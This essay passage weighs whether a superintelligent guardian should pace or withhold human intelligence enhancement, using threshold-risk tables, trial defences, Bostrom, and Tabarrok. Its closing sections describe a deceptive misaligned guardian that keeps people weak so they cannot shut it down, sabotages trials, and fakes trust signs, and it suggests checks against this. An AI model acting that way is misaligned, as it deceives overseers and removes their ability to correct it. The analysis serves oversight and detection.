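The superintelligence tests whether the defences are good enough by staging trial attacks with harmless substitutes. It might release a harmless microbe in an airport, for example, to see whether sensors and filters contain it. The last column shows how many trials in a row the defences would have to pass for each step. Defences too weak for a step would pass that many in a row less than one time in 20.

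| Gain for everybody | Expected attackers | Share of attacks that defences must stop | Trials in a row to pass (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.0 | 74% | 10 |
| 10 points | 3.4 | 93% | 40 |
| 15 points | 11 | 97.7% | 130 |
| 20 points | 31 | 99.2% | 360 |
| 30 points | 182 | 99.86% | 2,150 |

People of present ability would be poor at imitating attackers who had gained another five points, so the superintelligence could enhance a small group of volunteers one step ahead of everybody else and ask them to design the trials. A group of 1,000 would be very unlikely to include anyone from the apocalyptic residual. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly recommends slowly enhancing a trusted team, but here the volunteers' work would make it possible to enhance everybody else.

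Suppose the defences pass 40 trials and everybody receives ten points. The volunteers then gain 15 points and begin the next series. On the 70th trial, a microbe gets through because the filters in one kind of train are badly fitted. The permitted gain stays at ten points, engineers replace the filters, and the count starts again from zero. If the defences later pass 130 trials in a row, everybody may have 15 points.

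The early steps are fairly easy, but the later ones are much harder. Defences that stop nine attacks in ten would be almost good enough for a gain of ten points, but they would have to fail about 70 times less often before everybody could gain 30 points. The trials also test only attacks that the volunteers think of, so a long run of successes is little evidence that the defences would stop a kind of attack nobody has tried.

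The pacing rule also uses up all the additional safety. If defences could stop 93 per cent of attacks while people stayed at their present level, the expected number of successful attacks would fall from 0.25 to about 0.02. Under the rule, people gain ten points and the number stays at 0.25. A more cautious superintelligence might keep half the improvement as safety. How to divide the improvement between safety and enhancement is a question about values, and people should have a say in it.

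The schedule would depend on how quickly people could install the defences and how long the superintelligence wanted to observe each new level. A drug with temporary effects would suit this policy better than genetic changes, because the superintelligence could lower the permitted level if a defence failed. With a drug, everybody could gain 30 points in 18 years if each of six five-point steps took three years.

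Goertzel's Nanny would instead give up control after a fixed time. A deadline guarantees that the restriction will end, but it may end before the world is ready. Waiting until defences pass a test makes readiness more likely, but the restriction might never end, particularly if there is a dominant recipe for ruin. A superintelligence could combine the two approaches by setting a date after which the restriction would lapse unless it showed people new evidence of danger.

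A superintelligence that paces access to enhancement may do so too slowly if it speeds up everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could soon produce a century of technological progress in a decade, while brains and institutions would still limit the speed of human decisions. In its illustration, events from 1925 onwards happen ten times as fast, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. Enhanced people might cope better with that speed, so delaying enhancement has its own dangers. The superintelligence could also slow technological progress, which might be wiser than rushing enhancement.

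### Several superintelligences instead of one

If several superintelligences exist, none of them can withhold enhancement by itself. If each of ten had an independent 10 per cent chance of deciding to release a method, the chance that at least one did so would be 65 per cent. This is the unilateralist's curse again. Superintelligences might escape it more easily than people because they could share their evidence and reasoning, but only if they had the same goals.

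Aligned superintelligences might well serve different countries. A government whose population had gained 15 IQ points could expect faster science and a stronger army, which would give its rivals a reason to enhance their own people before the defences were ready. Price and Vold fear a world in which people are at the mercy of some other tribe's AI. Each superintelligence might be perfectly aligned with its own country and still contribute to a race that was bad for everybody.

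The same lack of agreement would weaken interception. Bostrom argues that if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every country would need adequate safeguards, because a single country without them would endanger all the others. A country that, out of respect for privacy, refused to monitor its citizens would be as dangerous to its neighbours as an incompetent one.

The objection that control makes restriction unnecessary assumes that the world has already left the semi-anarchic default condition. The objection is much weaker if several independent superintelligences could recreate that condition among themselves. Attackers might also have help from a superintelligence, which would make the parity problem immediate even if nobody had been enhanced.

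Having several superintelligences would reduce the danger that one faulty or captured machine could control everybody. For similar reasons, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping the most advanced AI open to many parties, within and across countries. That protects people against a tyrant, but it also makes any worldwide restriction on enhancement harder to maintain. The superintelligences could try to agree on a common pace for enhancement and let each one inspect the others' clinics and laboratories. Any agreement would have to leave every country better off than a race would, or that country's superintelligence would have good reason to refuse.

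Building defences first requires the least agreement between countries. A country that installs air filters, tests its population for new diseases and stockpiles medicine protects its own people, whatever its neighbours decide about enhancement. Its superintelligence could also give other countries the designs for these defences, since a disease contained abroad is less likely to cross the border.

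## What restricting enhancement would cost and how people could check the reasons

People would have to live without enhancement until those defences were in place. How much they lost would depend partly on what a superintelligence could do for them in the meantime.

### What people would lose

Harris objected to delay mainly because people would die of causes that faster science could have prevented. An aligned superintelligence could do most of that science itself, so his objection largely wouldn't apply if the superintelligence withheld only enhancement and shared its medicines.

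Other benefits are harder to get from someone else. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, ape-like relatives of early humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour, because they lacked the abilities needed to appreciate them. A superintelligence could compose a symphony for them but couldn't make them hear it as a human does. People today may be missing something comparable. *HIA and X-risk part 1* gives a similar reason for valuing enhancement, which is that it would help people "to become more themselves".

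Achievement is a weaker example, since a superintelligence would outdo even enhanced people. But chess players still enjoy improving even though a phone can beat them.

People would also lose a choice about what kind of mind to have. In *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, Bostrom and Roache (2008) discuss longer lives and hold that members of a liberal society may live as they please if they don't significantly harm others. The same principle would protect a person who wanted to become more intelligent if this didn't significantly harm others, but whether it would is in dispute.

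A superintelligence might try to soften the restriction by allowing treatment for disease while forbidding enhancement, but Bostrom and Roache explain why that line is hard to draw. If a disease lowers a very gifted woman's ability by one standard deviation, she may still be above average, and curing her would raise her further above it. An 80-year-old who regained the quick mind of his twenties could call the change either therapy or enhancement. In the threshold model, danger depends only on how able people are, so a cured genius is as dangerous as an equally able enhanced person. The superintelligence would have to refuse some patients or accept a little extra risk. Accepting the risk seems clearly better, since a restriction can tolerate millions of exceptions.

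The most worrying consequence of restricting enhancement is a lasting gap in power. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes AIs that care about humanity roughly as people might care about a civilization of intelligent octopuses, enough to save it from dying out if that took few resources and little risk. If such AIs kept their values stable, they could protect people indefinitely while also keeping them weak. Life might be comfortable, but nobody would know whether the AIs were doing their best for people or only the minimum. Unlike a curfew, a limit on intelligence restricts the ability people need to judge whether the limit is justified.

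### The bleeding world and permanent stagnation

Bostrom thinks technology probably endangers civilization more than nature does. In a note to his 2019 paper, Bostrom adds that this might not hold if the world is already losing potential value at a significant rate, an idea he calls the "bleeding world hypothesis". He gives five conditions that could make it true:

1. We care a lot about people alive now, who are dying of causes such as ageing and so losing the chance of far better lives.
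2. We care a lot about present suffering that better technology could prevent.
3. Something outside our control, such as a natural disaster, could destroy civilization at any time, so the risk adds up while we wait.
4. Unknown physics would let us start fast-growing processes that create value, such as a cascade of baby universes full of happy beings.
5. Other superintelligences, which can affect things we care about, are impatient for us to advance.

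The first condition is easy to quantify. About 60 million people die each year, so a 20-year delay would come too late for 1.2 billion people, as many as would die in the smallest pandemic that Bostrom counts as devastation. But these deaths are mainly a reason not to withhold medicine. A superintelligence that cured ageing and withheld only enhancement would prevent most of them. People would have to wait for any kinds of well-being that require a better mind, but they would live to receive them.

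In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of people alive now. Bostrom and Roache estimate that people who didn't age would live about 1,000 years on average. By a crude calculation, someone with 40 years left would therefore gain expected years from a treatment that killed fewer than 96 per cent of patients and stopped ageing in the rest.

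In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Someone who accepts that case for superintelligence can still reject it for enhancement, because gaining 30 IQ points would not extend anyone's life by 960 years. The calculation also leaves out people not yet born, who would lose the most if civilization ended.

Withholding enhancement forever would be much harder to defend than delaying it. Bostrom's classification of existential risks includes "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest level of technology possible. A guardian that froze all technology would cause this. If it advanced technology itself but left people unenhanced, the outcome would be closer to another of his categories, "flawed realization", in which technology matures but the future is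 irreparably poor compared with what it could have been. A comfortable future with people of present ability might not be bad enough to fit that category. Still, a guardian that cares about the long run can't treat indefinite delay as the safe choice.

### Whether less intelligence would be better

The reversal test that Benson-Tilsen uses comes from Bostrom and Ord, who designed it to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They suspect this bias in anyone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence but can't explain why the present level is best.

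Bostrom and Ord give evidence that this bias is common. In one survey, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who had a reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those other customers, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep the service they had.

A defender of restriction can pass the simple Reversal Test, because lowering intelligence would reduce the number of attackers but do other harm. Bostrom and Ord also have a stronger version, the Double Reversal Test. In it, a poison enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage, so everybody takes a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add fresh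 poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

In the threshold model, if the poison had lowered everyone's score by 15 points, the expected number of attackers would rise from 0.25 to 11 once it disappeared. Anyone who thinks a 15-point gain is too dangerous therefore seems committed to recommending more poison.

The best reply is that adding poison seems absurd largely because poisoning people is wrong whatever the consequences, and that sense of absurdity isn't evidence about how many people would die in attacks. A fairer question is whether the poison should disappear overnight or over 30 years, if air filters and disease tests would be ready by then. Preferring 30 years isn't absurd. But anyone who makes this reply can no longer claim that the present level of intelligence is the right one. They can argue only for building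 defences before raising intelligence, which doesn't justify withholding enhancement forever.

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best point. A guardian would therefore find the test hardest to answer if it refused even a first step of five points.

*The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke, 2016) argues that critics of enhancement can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord think. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* (Caviola, Mannino and colleagues, 2014) lists several biases besides status quo bias, including scope insensitivity, the tendency to respond to a harm with little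 regard for its size. Someone with that bias may take the possible deaths of a billion people too lightly, so correcting for bias doesn't automatically favour enhancement.

### The claim of a person who threatens nobody

Suppose a schoolteacher who has never hurt anyone asks for another 30 points. In the threshold model, enhancing a single random person by that much has a negligible chance of creating an attacker, about one in 44 million, because only 2.3 per cent of people would pass the threshold and only one in a million of those would be willing to attack.

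But if one attacker could kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, the average toll under Bostrom's log-uniform prior is about 900 million. Enhancing one random person would then add about 20 expected deaths. By comparison, the United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year and roughly 240 million licensed drivers, or one death for every 120 people who drive for 50 years. Society accepts that risk when it licenses drivers, but it would not license an activity that killed an average of 20 people per participant.

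The teacher's claim becomes much stronger as defences improve, even if her character and the share of people willing to kill stay the same. If defences limited every attack to a million deaths, there would be one expected death for every 44 people enhanced, about three times the toll of driving. If they also stopped 99 attacks in 100, there would be one for every 4,400.

The teacher also has a personal interest in the restriction. On the earlier estimates, giving everybody 30 IQ points would raise the risk of devastation from about 5 to 79 per cent. Since devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, her own chance of being killed would rise by at least 11 percentage points. She might well prefer a world in which nobody, herself included, is enhanced yet. If the danger were a thousand times smaller, her added risk of being killed would be about one in 9,000, close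 to an American's yearly chance of dying on the roads, and many people would accept that for 30 IQ points.

Quarantine is a closer model for the restriction than a driving licence. Anyone who passes a test can get a licence, but no test reliably detects a would-be mass murderer. Quarantine confines healthy people because a few among them, whom nobody can yet identify, may be infected. However, a quarantine normally ends after a known number of days, and a court can ask whether a milder measure would be enough. In 2014 the American state of Maine tried to confine Kaci Hickox to her home after she had treated Ebola patients in Sierra Leone as a nurse. A judge refused, because she had no symptoms and daily monitoring was enough.

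Long confinement on health grounds is rare. New York isolated Mary Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid without being ill, for about 26 years in total, and it had evidence that she had herself infected people. Nobody has such evidence against the schoolteacher. But a person without enhancement remains free to live as people live now. Bostrom suggests that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Withholding 30 points from everybody would restrict 44 million people for every attacker prevented, but would burden each of them far less than prison would.

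A guardian could therefore fairly make the teacher wait for enhancement if the danger is real, everyone waits on the same terms, and the wait ends as defences improve. Without those conditions, the teacher would be giving up enhancement for other people's safety with no prospect of getting anything in return.

### Tabarrok on the power to stabilize the world

Enforcing the restriction would require great power, and the writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks such power is one of the main dangers. In his 2022 essay "Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World," he argues that the global surveillance Bostrom describes would probably increase existential risk.

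Tabarrok points out that states have come closer than anyone else to devastating civilization. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. He compares a global state to a powerful AI because each would first have to stay in power, whatever its official purpose. A global state would therefore have reason to crush dissent, blame scapegoats and hold back any technology that might create rivals. It would also want nuclear weapons and advanced AI for itself, so it might search for black balls. He adds that governments may not solve a problem even when they can. Many subsidize fossil fuels, for example, when they could tax them.

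These are strong reasons to distrust a human world government. But the historical record of how states have used power doesn't show what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In that world, having no such government might have been worse. Bostrom also lists many of the same dangers and says he has not decided whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh them.

Much of Tabarrok's argument wouldn't apply to an aligned superintelligence, because it would have no career, family or party to protect. But the reasoning about staying in power would fully apply to a misaligned one, which could avoid rivals very effectively by keeping people at their present intelligence.

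Tabarrok instead proposes fast and widespread progress. He assumes that every black ball has at least one antidote among the other balls. Drawing several balls at once then improves the odds, because the antidote may arrive with the black ball. But the improvement can be small. With 100 balls drawn one at a time, a particular black ball comes before its only antidote half the time. Drawing ten at a time reduces this only to about 45 per cent.

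He also argues that faster progress shortens the time between the appearance of a danger and a defense against it. This is a good reason to speed up research if the number of attackers stays the same. But enhancement would also increase the number of attackers, so more people could die even if the period of danger were shorter.

### When a deceptive guardian gives the same reasons

A misaligned superintelligence might want people to stay weak so that they could never switch it off. It would hardly announce this. It would talk about pathogens and the one person in a million, and the argument would be just as good as when an aligned superintelligence made it. Bayes' rule shows how little anyone could learn from hearing it:

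odds of alignment after a sign = odds before × (chance that an aligned guardian shows the sign ÷ chance that a deceptive one does)

If aligned and deceptive guardians were each 95 per cent likely to give the security argument, hearing it would not change the odds that a guardian is aligned. If 90 per cent of aligned guardians and 30 per cent of deceptive ones would show a particular sign, seeing it would triple those odds. Five such signs would multiply them by 243 if the signs were independent. But a guardian that can fake one sign can probably fake the others, so seeing all five might raise the odds little more than seeing one.

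An aligned guardian might also have to keep its best evidence secret. If it had found a cheap way to kill billions, publishing the proof would reveal the method. But if a ruler can always justify its decisions by citing a secret danger, nobody can hold it to account. Howard Morland gave a similar reason for publishing his article on the hydrogen bomb. In a passage Bostrom quotes, he wrote that letting a few experts declare topics off-limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual.

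Bostrom also warns that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. Enhancement would be such an experiment, because enhanced people could reconsider whether withholding it was justified.

### Five signs and how to fake them

Nobody seems to have proposed a way to tell these guardians apart. The signs in this table are a suggestion, based partly on how democracies try to limit emergency powers, and no one has tested them on a superintelligence.

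| Sign | How a deceptive guardian could imitate it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | Set a standard and secretly make sure people never meet it | People design and run the tests |
| Expiry date | Discover a new danger whenever the date approaches | People already hold a working method of enhancement |
| Least restrictive measure | Lift only the restrictions it doesn't need | People compare what it forbids with what is dangerous |
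| Trusted auditors enhanced first | Choose them, or alter them so that they trust it | People choose them and test their judgement |
| Real progress over time | Allow small steps that never threaten it | Each step makes people better at checking |

A deceptive guardian loses nothing by announcing criteria. Suppose it promises everybody a ten-point enhancement once defences have passed 40 trials in a row. If it also runs the trials, it can loosen a filter before the 39th so that the defences fail. People of ordinary ability could catch crude sabotage by running the trials themselves, since releasing a harmless microbe in an airport and measuring how far it spreads is simple enough. They would find it harder to judge a claim that the trials had missed a new kind of attack, because that claim could easily be true.

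Expiry dates have a poor record even among humans. After the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which would lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Successive versions stayed in force for more than 25 years, until a permanent law replaced them. Repeated extensions would still be some evidence against a guardian. If an honest guardian had a 20 per cent chance of needing an extension at each date, it would need three in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. The chance would be higher if the same obstacle caused all three, so people should ask whether the reason changes each time.

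An expiry date would mean more if the guardian gave people the method in advance, perhaps split among several countries that could combine the parts only after that date. A deceptive guardian could hand over a method that didn't work, so somebody would have to test it on volunteers first.

People can partly judge whether a restriction is the mildest that would work by looking at its targets. A guardian worried about pathogens should care most about laboratories and DNA orders. If it also restricted independent computers, or research into how AI systems make decisions, it would be protecting itself, though it might say that such research could produce a dangerous rival. As an example of a mild condition, Bostrom and Roache suggest that if longer lives threatened to overcrowd the planet, people who wanted them could agree to limit how many children they had. Enhanced people could similarly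 agree to closer checks when they bought laboratory supplies. A guardian that rejected every such offer without a specific reason would look suspicious.

Enhancing auditors first is probably the most informative sign, because it gives some people the ability that a deceptive guardian would want to keep from everyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes enhancing researchers, who would only have to become capable enough for their particular task. Auditors likewise wouldn't have to match the guardian, since checking an argument is often easier than finding it. People could test the auditors with arguments for restriction, some of which contained deliberate errors. If the auditors found the errors in everyone's arguments except the guardian's, the guardian might have tampered with their minds.

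Even honest auditors could miss a deception far above their level, and a guardian confident that they would miss it might allow the audit. As the only enhanced people, the auditors might also come to like their position and recommend that everyone else wait. Having several groups work separately, and requiring each to explain its conclusions to ordinary people, would reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

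Real progress is the slowest sign to appear and the hardest to fake, because a guardian that raises everybody by 30 points over 18 years has given up much of what a deceptive one would want, whatever its motives. But if its own abilities grow faster than people's, it can raise theirs while the gap still widens. People should therefore measure whether they are getting better at finding flaws in the guardian's work, as well as how many points they have gained.

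If the guardian already controlled every laboratory, computer and weapon, people who discovered that it had lied could do nothing about it. These checks would therefore be most useful before people gave it that control, while they could still refuse and the guardian was still limited enough for them to catch it cheating.
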